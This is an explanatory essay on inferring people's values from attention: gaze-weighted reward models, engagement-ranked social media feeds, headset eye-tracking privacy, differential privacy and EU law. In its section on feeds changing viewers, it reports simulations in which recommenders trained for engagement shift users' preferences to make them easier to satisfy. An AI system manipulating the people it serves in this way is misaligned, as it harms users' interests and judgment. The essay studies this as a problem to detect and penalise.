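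Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train reward models on gaze without ratings. They suggest using gaze to decide how much each rating should count. A developer could multiply the loss for each comparison, −log P(A over B), by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a hesitant choice would change the model less than a confident one. Developers could also discard doubtful comparisons or ask a second person to review them.

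IFLLM hints that it helps to weight comparisons by confidence. The language models trained on the workers' own choices improved by only 0.11 points, less than a third as much as those trained on mouse-based predictions of the choices. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which gave more weight to predictions the reward model was confident about, whereas the workers' choices had no measure of confidence. But this confidence was a statistical model's, and a model without gaze data produced the best result, so the finding supports weighting comparisons more than it supports eye tracking.

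To learn a person's reasons, a system would need to know which part of an answer they attended to. For computer code, *EyeMulator* (2025) mapped the recorded gaze of 27 programmers onto the parts of programs and used the result as feedback on individual tokens when training language models on preferences. Similarly, if Elena looked for a long time at a paragraph about hens, an assistant could give that paragraph more weight in explaining her choice. WebGazer is too inaccurate to do this with ordinary text, since its error is 12 letters or more. A better tracker would show which paragraph she looked at, but not whether she found it important, confusing or false.

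To show that gaze adds information to ratings, researchers would have to test it against something other than the ratings themselves. To test whether gaze reveals confidence, they could ask the same people to make the same choices again a few weeks later. If gaze during the first session predicts which choices people will reverse, it contains information about how firm their preferences are, regardless of how confident they said they were. To test whether gaze reveals people's reasons, researchers could train two reward models on the same ratings, one with gaze data and one without, and compare how well they predict choices in unfamiliar situations. A model that had learned from Elena's gaze why she prefers free-range eggs should be better at predicting what she will think of the egg substitute made from peas. It would also help to compare the models' predictions with what she decides after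 time to reflect and a chance to correct factual mistakes.

Such a test would need two comparisons to be convincing. In the first, the researchers would replace each person's gaze data with that of someone else who had read the same answers. If accuracy stayed the same, the gaze data would only be providing information about the text, as the predicted gaze in GazeReward does. In the second, they would replace the gaze data with answers to the short questions "How sure are you?" and "What decided it?" If Elena's answers worked just as well, the assistant wouldn't need to track her gaze.

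## Ranking a feed by viewing time

The reward models trained on recorded gaze or mouse movements learned from a few dozen people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that more than 5 billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. Recommender systems, which choose what each of these people sees, rely heavily on what people stop at and how long they stay. This makes them the largest attempt so far to infer what people want from what they attend to. When a video fills Elena's phone screen, the app times how long it stays there and counts that as time she spent watching, without tracking her eyes.

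### From a pause to a score

Meta, which owns Instagram, describes how Instagram ranks its feed in *Instagram Feed AI system*, a page it updated in June 2026. The system gathers recent posts from the accounts a user follows, and a quick model picks about 700 of them. Other models then predict how long the user would spend on each post and how likely she is to skip it. They also predict whether she would stay on the first post for more than 10 seconds and whether it would keep her in the feed for the rest of the session. Finally, the system scores about 500 posts and puts them in order.

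One prediction is how likely the user is to "enjoy" a post. It is based on likes, comments, reshares and the time she spends on the post, adjusted for the type of media. If Elena looks at a photo for longer than people usually do, the system can count this as a sign of enjoyment.

Meta (2023) published the general form of the score for Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new:

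score = a × P(like) + b × P(click) − c × P(asks for less) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will do something, such as click on a post or ask to see less like it. The company sets the weights a, b and c. The sum can include a prediction about viewing time in the same way. Meta calls the result its approximation of the value that a post brings to the user. It tunes the weights to find a trade-off that "maximizes our goals without hurting other important metrics", rather than getting them by asking users what they value.

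TikTok likewise predicts whether a user will finish a video, skip it or spend a certain amount of time on it, and combines these predictions with others about likes, comments and shares. Neither company ranks by viewing time alone, though they have little other data on users who rarely like or comment.

### An invented example

Suppose Elena's app has three videos to show her and can predict exactly how long she will watch each. The next day, it asks her how glad she is to have seen each one, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The numbers in this example are invented.

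| Video | Viewing time | Rating the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Two strangers shouting at each other about veganism | 48 seconds | 1 |
| A collection of kitchen accidents | 30 seconds | 3 |
| A farmer explaining the labels on egg cartons | 20 seconds | 5 |

Ranking Elena's feed by viewing time puts the shouting first and the farmer last, while ranking it by her later ratings does the opposite. She kept watching the shouting because she wanted to know how it would end, and the farmer needed only 20 seconds to tell her something useful.

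The app's designers could combine viewing time with her rating by counting each point of the rating as w seconds of viewing. The farmer's video would then score 20 + 5w and the shouting 48 + w, so the farmer's video would rank higher if w were more than 7. But the designers can't work out w from viewing times, so they have to decide how much her later judgment should count. In practice, they would also have ratings for very few videos.

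Her ratings could mislead them too, since she may give the answer that sounds respectable. The two orders will often match, because people also watch what they are glad to have seen. To find out how much the orders differ on a real platform, researchers have to ask users about the posts its algorithm picked for them.

### The Twitter audit

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed, so that they could separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of whom to follow. Participants then went through both sets in a random order and said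 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue.

Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The tweets it picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them and worse about the political group they didn't belong to, but also slightly happier.

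Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. If time on the platform were a good measure of what people want, we would expect a much stronger preference for the algorithm's tweets.

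Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 the person had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, and they made readers happier. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed did, and about as much towards the other side.

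This result complicates the idea that engagement brings out people's worst impulses and reflection corrects them. Elena may well say yes when she has time to think about whether she wants more tweets mocking her political opponents. She might change her answer if she thought for longer, since a quick answer about a tweet is only a stated preference. The small pool of tweets also limits the comparison. The algorithm had picked about half of them, so a user who would have welcomed polite disagreement may have had none to choose.

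X has since replaced the algorithm, so the 2023 results may not describe today's feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version published in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement, now with a model adapted from the language model Grok. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research considers the new code less transparent than it looks, because some preferences that were explicit in earlier versions are now hard to find inside the model.

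### Time that people would rather not spend

Viewing time and later judgment diverge partly because people find it hard to stop viewing. Allcott and colleagues measured this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

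The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39% reduction. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit.

Other participants could set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. 89% used the feature without being paid to, and average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could simply stop when they wanted to.

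Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They inferred this share from the difference between people's plans and their behaviour, rather than asking participants for it. When asked directly, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% didn't want to change it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original paper on the experiment, also found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so their own estimates may be too low.

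Individuals differ widely from this average. By the model's estimate, poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants weren't typical Americans, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have become much more popular since then.

If the estimate is roughly right, people would still choose about two thirds of the time they spend on these apps. The other third wouldn't change the order in which a recommender system ranks videos if it were spread evenly over everything people watch, but it probably isn't. If Elena's unwanted minutes mostly go to videos of people shouting at each other, ranking by viewing time will place those videos too high every day, and more data won't correct the error. Her grocery receipts had the same problem, because her mistakes there all favoured the cheap box.

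### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

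Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the person really wants. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". When it does, the user carries on without considering whether to stop.

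A visit then has two phases. The reflective self is interested in 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So, for a user who decides to visit at all,

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Elena, v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She watches five videos per visit on average and gets a benefit of 2.5. The app's designers then change the selection, and her average rises to six videos. If they chose videos that hold her considered interest for longer, raising q to 5/6, her benefit rises to 3. If they used cliffhangers that raised p to 1/2, her benefit falls to 1.5. In both cases, the designers see only that she watches six videos instead of five.

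If they keep adding cliffhangers, her visits get longer until p reaches about 0.71. She then watches 7.5 videos per visit and gets no benefit. If p rises further, she is better off staying away, so her use drops from its highest level to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some heavy users go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose v = 1.5 + p and the other numbers stay the same. Elena's benefit then grows until p is about 0.55, when she watches about six videos per visit. After that it shrinks, reaching zero when she watches about 12. The designers can't tell from the length of her visits when more viewing starts to reduce her benefit.

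The model assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so even a company with no interest in selling advertisements could harm its users by relying on their viewing time. But the model also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will do for them. If people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, Elena might keep coming back long after her visits had stopped doing her any good.

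In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be better evidence of people's considered preferences than long visits. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that infers those preferences from when people come back. But people can also open an app out of habit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, more than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up, when few people reflect much.

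### When the feed changes the viewer

What Elena watches today also depends on what the app showed her last month, though the example so far has treated her preferences as fixed. Meta said in 2023 that it could retrain its models every hour on new data. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), about a feature that highlights videos a user's friends have reacted to, describes a "continuous feedback loop" in which people's reactions become training data.

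Suppose Elena at first watches videos of people shouting for an average of 22 seconds each, and farming videos for 20. Because of this tiny difference, the app shows her more shouting. After a month she knows the regular characters and wants to follow their feud, so she watches each video for 40 seconds. She sees few farming videos and no longer knows what is happening in them. The app's designers now have strong evidence that she prefers the shouting, but their own system produced much of that evidence. The experiments with coloured circles showed that rewards can train people to look at things they don't care about, and a feed can give small rewards all day.

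*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) examines this problem with simulated users. A system that plans ahead to increase engagement has an incentive to change people's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. In one simulation, a recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they had started with. A second recommender, trained with a penalty for causing unwanted shifts, achieved less engagement, scoring 5.28 by the later preferences, but it scored 6.21 by the original ones.

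Users' original preferences aren't always the right standard, because people can learn to like new things. If a feed introduces Elena to birdwatching and she comes to love it, the feed shouldn't be judged by her earlier indifference. The researchers therefore also judged the systems by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. By that standard, the first recommender scored −1.09 and the second 4.57. Because the researchers decided how preferences change in the simulation, these results show that the problem can arise and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how strongly real feeds change people.

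On a real platform, designers could show a small group of users a partly random feed and see how their interests develop. If a taste for shouting like Elena's grew only in people with the normal feed, the designers would have good reason to discount it. This comparison would still miss some of the platform's influence. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm also affects whom people follow and what other users post to get attention, so even a chronological feed isn't free of its influence.

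Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, regard directing one's attention well as a moral skill. They argue that today's recommender systems tend to interfere with people's ability to attend to what matters morally, but they don't think this is inevitable. There is far more online than anyone could look through, and a better system could help people find what deserves their attention.

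Their argument also suggests that a feed can make attention a less reliable measure of values. Joan noticed the tired woman on the subway because she was in the habit of noticing such things. If a feed picks what she looks at for two hours a day, she may get less practice, and what catches her eye may come to reflect the feed more than her concern for others. She might still endorse that concern on reflection as strongly as ever, but an observer who relied on her attention would wrongly conclude that she had stopped caring.

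### The case for engagement data

Engagement data still have advantages. Like mouse movements, they require no effort from users, and they cover nearly everything people see. They can also reveal wishful thinking in survey answers. Elena may say in a survey that she wants more documentaries about farming, but if she skips every one that appears, her answer probably describes the person she would like to be. And if she watches comedy for half an hour after a hard day, her viewing time is a good guide to what she wants then.

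People also benefit a lot from products they overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users, beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

These points support using engagement to find out what interests people. They give less support to using it to measure what people value, because someone can be very interested in things she would rather not have in her life. Most proposed remedies therefore keep the engagement data and add something to it.

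### Surveys and controls

Meta now asks some users of Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match for someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4% with the earlier rules.

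Meta then added the model's predictions to its ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High ratings in the survey rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%, so a company can ask people what they like and use the answers without losing their attention.

But the model itself depends on engagement data. Few people answer the survey, so the model uses the main system's predictions of likes, viewing time and so on to estimate how everyone else would have answered. The survey also appears straight after the video, and the answer may depend on when people are asked, as it did with moral choices. And because the survey asks about interests, Elena could truthfully say that a shouting match about veganism matched hers very well and still wish, an hour later, that she had never seen it.

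Platforms also let users correct their feeds directly. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists a "Not Interested" button and a setting for seeing more or less of certain types of content. Twitter's 2023 formula gave such negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. But some TikTok users complain that unwanted videos keep coming even after they press "Not Interested", Ars Technica reported in *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026).

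Controls may also fail because people don't know how to describe what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested two kinds of feed against a baseline, one that users set up by hand and one based on an interview about what they wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. They preferred the feed set up by hand 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. This gives some support to Edelman's view that people reveal more about what they want in a good interview than on a form.

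### Reranking

A more direct approach is to rank posts by the values they express. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and the preservation of nature. A language model scored each post on a user's X feed from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. Each value score was multiplied by its weight, and the results were added to give the post's score. If Elena gave caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5 and every other value a weight of 0, a post that scored 4 for caring and 2 for wealth would get (1 × 4) + (−0.5 × 2) = 3.

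In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They correctly identified which version contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, people set the weights themselves. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two rankings put any two posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

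This shows that a ranking can follow people's stated values in a way they recognise, but not that they are better off with it or that X's order goes against their values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that people may not want to see their values in their feed. Elena, for example, cares about animals but may not want to see slaughterhouse footage every morning.

Other experiments have reranked feeds to benefit society. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts in their feeds that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and the researchers showed people more or fewer of them. This moved people's feelings about the other party by about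 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. Others added news from reliable sources, or political posts that should appeal to both parties or that contradicted stereotypes about them. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

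Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If these figures are right, X's own ranking wasn't maximizing viewing time. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the researchers couldn't see whether people offset these changes on their phones.

People in the alternative groups also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The decline was largest among those who got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome facts are unpleasant to read, and that the new posts may have replaced ones people found meaningful.

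Neither the worse experience nor the fall in polarisation shows whether the new feeds suited people's values. People may be glad, on reflection, to have read something unpleasant, and the researchers, not the participants, chose the goal of reducing polarisation. To find out, the researchers could describe the five rankings to people, let them choose one after some thought, and ask six months later whether they would choose the same one.

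## Gaze data from headsets and glasses

A video app on Elena's phone can't tell which part of the picture she looks at. A headset that she controls with her eyes has to track where she looks all the time, because her gaze replaces a mouse pointer. Its cameras also sit close to her eyes, which avoids many of the problems with the webcams that Chang and colleagues used to collect training data. If companies ever infer values from gaze on a large scale, they will probably use devices like this. The data that leave the headset are the first limit on what they could learn.

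### From the eye to the app

Apple Vision Pro projects invisible patterns of light onto each eye and films them with infrared cameras. Elena selects a button by looking at it and tapping her fingers together. During set-up, the headset also measures her eyes. Apple promises in *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) that these measurements stay on the device and that the headset doesn't share her eye input with apps, websites or Apple.

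Suppose Elena is shopping for eggs in a virtual shop. She looks at the welfare label for four seconds and at the price for two, then selects the cheap eggs. The headset's operating system, visionOS, works out where she is looking and highlights the box, but it does this outside the shop's app. When she taps her fingers, the app receives her selection but no record of how long she looked at the label or the price. AppleInsider quotes Apple's explanation that what we look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process".

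An assistant made by another company could therefore learn Elena's revealed preferences on this headset, but nothing about her attention. This protects her, but it also limits people who need apps that follow their eyes. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a developer asks how to adapt Dasher, a program that lets people with severe motor impairments type by looking at letters. An Apple engineer replies that gaze "is not exposed outside the system" and suggests tracking the head instead, which won't help someone who can only move their eyes.

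Apple has since made one exception, for foveated streaming. Streaming a detailed virtual scene from another computer takes a lot of data, but people see fine detail only where they are looking, so the computer can send that part of the picture in full quality and the rest in lower quality. To do this, the computer needs the approximate region where the person is looking, as Apple's *Foveated Streaming* explains. According to UploadVR's *visionOS 26.4 Released With VR Foveated Streaming, Improved Spatial Audio*, developers had never received this kind of information on visionOS before. The chip maker NVIDIA supplied the first streaming software, and NVIDIA's *Foveated Streaming Framework* specifies that the software doesn't pass the region on to the game or other application.

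With visionOS 27, other companies can supply the streaming software too. An Apple engineer explained the conditions in a 2026 reply in the thread *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*. Apple reviews each company's extension, which then receives only approximate eye input and runs separately from the app that uses it. The user has to give permission every time a session starts. In another thread, *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, a developer asked whether Apple would share summaries, such as how long someone's gaze stays in a region, without the exact direction. Someone would need summaries like these to infer values from dwell time, but the engineer replied that Apple restricts eye input to streaming.

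Apple's policy relies on the finger tap to clearly separate choosing from looking. But *Apple Quietly Lays The Groundwork For Its Smart Glasses With visionOS 27* (Saleem, 2026) lists new features that let users expand a notification just by looking at it and talk to the assistant Siri by looking towards it. If a glance counts as a command, a system that records only commands will also record some glances.

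### What other makers share

Eye tracking is off by default on Meta's Quest Pro headset. If Elena turns it on, the headset films her eyes, estimates where she is looking and deletes the images. Apps can receive this estimate, which Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) calls "abstracted gaze data". When Elena opens an app that uses eye tracking, the headset shows a permission request. If she agrees, the app receives her gaze data continuously while she uses it.

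In the virtual shop, the app drew the shelf, so it has the welfare label's position and can easily work out that Elena looked at the label for four seconds. Meta requires developers to follow its rules on user data but warns that it doesn't control how developers use, store or share the gaze data.

Some gaze data can also reach Meta. Its servers may process gaze to animate the eyes of a user's avatar, for example when several people play together. If the headset crashes, it sends Meta a log that may include recent gaze data and the calibration for the user's eyes. Users can choose to share additional data about how they use the headset, including eye-tracking data, which Meta uses to personalise their experience.

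Android XR, Google's system for headsets and glasses, also lets apps request gaze data. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* lists one permission for coarse eye tracking, intended for avatars, and one for fine tracking, intended for selecting things. Google classes both as "dangerous", which means an app has to ask the user for them while it is running. Khronos, the industry group behind a common standard for such devices, strongly recommends that apps ask for "active and specific acceptance" before they store or transfer gaze data, but the technology doesn't enforce this.

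Glasses that people wear all day would pose a greater privacy risk. To record what Elena looks at in a real shop, they would need a second camera facing outwards, because the direction of her gaze alone doesn't show what is there. The combined record would include the egg shelf and the strangers she looks at on the way there.

### A leak through the avatar

A user's avatar can reveal where they are looking even when the gaze data stay on the device. Vision Pro users can appear in video calls as a Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with theirs. In 2024, security researchers found that people watching the avatar could work out some of what a user typed with their eyes. AppleInsider's *A unique attack could steal your passwords from Apple Vision Pro* describes the risk to passwords. Apple fixed the problem by hiding the avatar's movements while the user types.

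The fix doesn't cover everything an avatar's eyes might reveal. According to Apple's *Persona & Privacy*, an app with permission to use someone's Persona receives a video of its movements. If the avatar makes convincing eye contact, the video has to reveal something about where its user is looking. But it is a much poorer record than the headset's own data, and nobody has shown that it reveals values.

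### What else gaze reveals

A company that collects gaze data to find out what Elena values will also collect other information about her. Her identity is one of the better-supported examples. People differ in how quickly their eyes move and how their pupils react, and software can recognise them by these differences. In tests on virtual reality recordings, software identified up to 85% of users from their gaze, although it only had to pick them out of small groups. An app could use such a method to link Elena's work account to her private one.

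Gaze also reveals expertise. Experts in chess, surgery and several sports look at a scene differently from beginners, often going straight to the parts that matter. This makes values harder to infer, because a vet may look closely at hens out of professional habit and an assistant could mistake that for concern.

The evidence on health is broad but harder to apply to an individual. Researchers have found unusual eye movements in people with Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and depression, among other conditions. In some experiments on people with an addiction, the strength of their attention to drug-related pictures predicted relapse. In another experiment, biases in people's attention predicted their depression scores more than two years later.

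Most of these results are differences between groups in a laboratory, and even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a headset could detect 90% of people with depression and correctly clear 90% of those without it. Among 1,000 users, of whom 50 are depressed, it would flag 45 people correctly and 95 incorrectly, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. An insurer or employer might act on them anyway, so inaccurate inferences are a privacy problem too.

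Researchers have also used gaze and pupil size to study sexual interest, such as which faces or bodies hold a person's attention. They usually show people selected pictures in controlled lighting. Pupils also widen with pain, noise or a darker room, and people look for a long time at faces they recognise, fear or find confusing. Inferring someone's orientation from ordinary use of a headset is therefore much more speculative than measuring a response in the laboratory. The inference would be easier if a company could choose what to show people and watch their reactions over months.

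Researchers tracked the eyes of 42 people on an errand across a university campus and could predict four of five major personality traits better than chance. Such predictions can still be wrong about many individuals. More recently, researchers have trained models to predict from gaze how private a person considers an image. This is fairly close to inferring an attitude, but a rating of pictures on a seven-point scale doesn't show how much someone would give up to protect their privacy.

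*From Gaze to Data* (2025) warns of similar risks when developers use gaze to guide generative AI, since the data can reveal emotions and medical conditions. Tobii, a Swedish eye-tracker maker, calls what companies infer from eye data about people's mental states or interests "psychographic" data. A finding that Elena cares about animals would seem to belong in this category.

### Why consent is weak

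If Elena gets a survey question about her health, she can skip it, or think about her answer and change it before she sends it. Her gaze often reveals the same information before she knows that it is being measured. Sudden movements draw her eyes, and she can't control how wide her pupils are. She could force herself not to look at the welfare label, but this would soon tire her, and the effort might show up in the recording.

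Gaze seems attractive as evidence of values because it is hard to fake. Elena can easily give a respectable answer in an interview, but she would find it much harder to control thousands of eye movements. Still, Cañigueral and Hamilton found that people look at others differently when they believe they are being watched, so the protection against faking is incomplete. A measure that is harder to fake also gives people less control over what they disclose.

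A permission screen lets Elena refuse to share her gaze data, but it gives her much less control over what a company infers from data she does share. If she allows a game to use her gaze so that her avatar can make eye contact, the same data could show which products hold her attention. She has no practical way to share only the part needed for eye contact. She also can't judge the risk well, because the company may later find new things to infer from the data.

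Refusing eye tracking could also make a headset much harder to use if Elena controls it with her eyes. One person's consent may not cover everyone who wears the headset. Meta notes that if someone else uses Elena's account while eye tracking is on, the headset may process that person's gaze too. The company leaves her responsible for whom she lets use the headset.

An assistant could give Elena back some of the control that a survey offers. It could analyse her gaze on the device, tell her "You seem to care how the hens were kept", and let her correct or delete that conclusion before using it. She could then stop the assistant from using what it inferred from a glance she couldn't withhold. The assistant would again depend on what she says, as Klingefjord and colleagues do when they ask participants to approve their values cards. It would also have to show her every conclusion it drew, including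 ones about her health that she might not want to read.

### A right to attention

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that people have a right to attention. Jasper Tran derives a legal right to attention from American law. Under this right, people may direct their attention as they like, and others may not impose distractions on them. Anuj Puri defends a narrower right to "attentional privacy", which protects people from intrusive and addictive technology. Puri bases it on people's fundamental interests and thinks it requires others to actively protect attention as well as leave it alone.

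One argument for such a right starts from the right against serious interference with the body, which most people accept. Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg point out that the usual reasons for that right also apply to the mind. If pushing someone onto a train track is wrong partly because it takes away control over their life, then so is brainwashing them. The last step is that attention is central to the mind, since people need it to perceive, remember and act, so protecting the mind means protecting attention.

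The last step is the weakest. Breathing is central to the body, but it doesn't follow that every slight effect on someone's breathing violates a right. Defenders of the right to attention accept this, and say that only significant interference without consent violates the right. A garish coat draws the eye but doesn't violate it. Neither does an ambulance siren, because the emergency justifies it. People can also waive the right, as a basketball player does by taking free throws in front of a hostile crowd.

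Tran and Puri's critics disagree with them about these limits. Tran and Puri both think that many companies violate the right by capturing people's attention for profit. Their critics reply that users often exchange their attention for something they want, such as a free video. If the exchange is voluntary, it may not violate the right, even if it is a bad bargain. Whether it is voluntary depends partly on how well people can stop, and Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that they often can't.

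The larger difficulty for inferring values is that the right to attention mainly concerns interference. A headset that silently records Elena's gaze doesn't distract her, but it lets the company find out what she attends to. If the company then uses the recording to time an offer for the moment she looks at the cheap eggs, it interferes with her, and the right to attention gives her grounds for complaint. The recording alone seems wrong for a different reason, just as it's wrong to read another passenger's medical records over her shoulder even if she never notices. Elena needs a right against others finding out what is on her mind, and most of the argument for a right to attention doesn't establish one.

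### Keeping data on the device and sending less

The simplest protection is to analyze the gaze data inside the headset. The cameras film the eyes, and the software works out the gaze direction, deletes the images, and identifies the button the user is looking at. Only the selection leaves the system, which removes most of what an app could learn about the user's identity or health. Users still have to trust the manufacturer, and the avatar leak shows that they also have to consider everything else the headset sends.

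Some apps need more than a selection, and the headset can then send them a summary. Instead of sending Elena's gaze position many times a second, it could report that she spent 60% of her looking time on welfare labels and 40% on prices. The summary contains no eye movement speeds or pupil sizes, so it is nearly useless for recognising her or guessing whether she has Parkinson's disease. But it does not protect her from someone finding out what she values, because it still shows how she divided her attention between welfare and price.

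### Adding noise

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to what the headset sends. It gives a precise guarantee. Let x and x′ be any two values that Elena's true share might have, such as 60% and 10%. For any report the headset could send,

P(report given x) ≤ e^ε × P(report given x′)

With continuous reports, P is a probability density. The number ε sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0, the report is equally likely whatever Elena looked at, so it reveals nothing. If ε is 1, no report is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one share as under another.

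To meet this guarantee for a share between 0 and 1, the headset can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 141 percentage points. Elena's true 60% could easily become −80% or 200%, so her report is almost useless by itself. But if 10,000 people send such reports, most of the noise cancels out, leaving a typical error of only 1.4 points in their average.

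A company could therefore use noisy reports to learn how much attention shoppers in general give to welfare labels, but not to build Elena an assistant that knows her values. If it collected a report from her every day for 200 days, it could average them and get within about 10 points of her true share, but the values of ε would add up to 200, making the privacy guarantee meaningless. A personal assistant has to work with accurate data inside the device instead.

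*Privacy-aware eye tracking using differential privacy* (2019) applied differential privacy to the gaze data of 20 people reading in virtual reality. The added noise prevented software from recognising the readers and protected information about their gender, but software could still tell what type of document they were reading. Steil (2019), in *Mobile Eye Tracking for Everyone*, presents this work as part of a larger study of eye tracking in daily life. Twenty people are too few to show how well the noise would protect privacy and keep the data useful across millions of users. Recognising a type of document also takes less precision than recognising an interest in hens.

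The researchers whose tests identified as many as 85% of users also tried protecting the gaze data by adding noise or making them coarser, without the formal guarantee of differential privacy. This cut the share of users that software could identify to as little as 30%, which is still too high for the data to count as anonymous. The changes also added an error of less than 1.5 degrees to predictions of where people would look next. Such an error matters little for streaming, but on a shelf 60 centimetres away it could amount to about 1.6 centimetres, enough to confuse a welfare label with the price beside it.

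In Ulm University's *Data, data, data*, a gaze privacy researcher makes the same point about precision and adds that no single method can guarantee privacy for every use of eye tracking. Dasher, for example, would need accurate gaze data to let someone type, so adding noise would make it worse for the people who need it most. It could run safely if the headset let it use gaze data on the device but stopped it from sending the data anywhere, much as Apple does with streaming extensions.

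### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers gaze data that a company can connect to a person, and anything the company infers about the person from that data. If an assistant infers from a user's gaze that she cares about animals, that inference is personal data too. The company needs a legal basis for using it, must tell her what it is for, and must usually let her see it.

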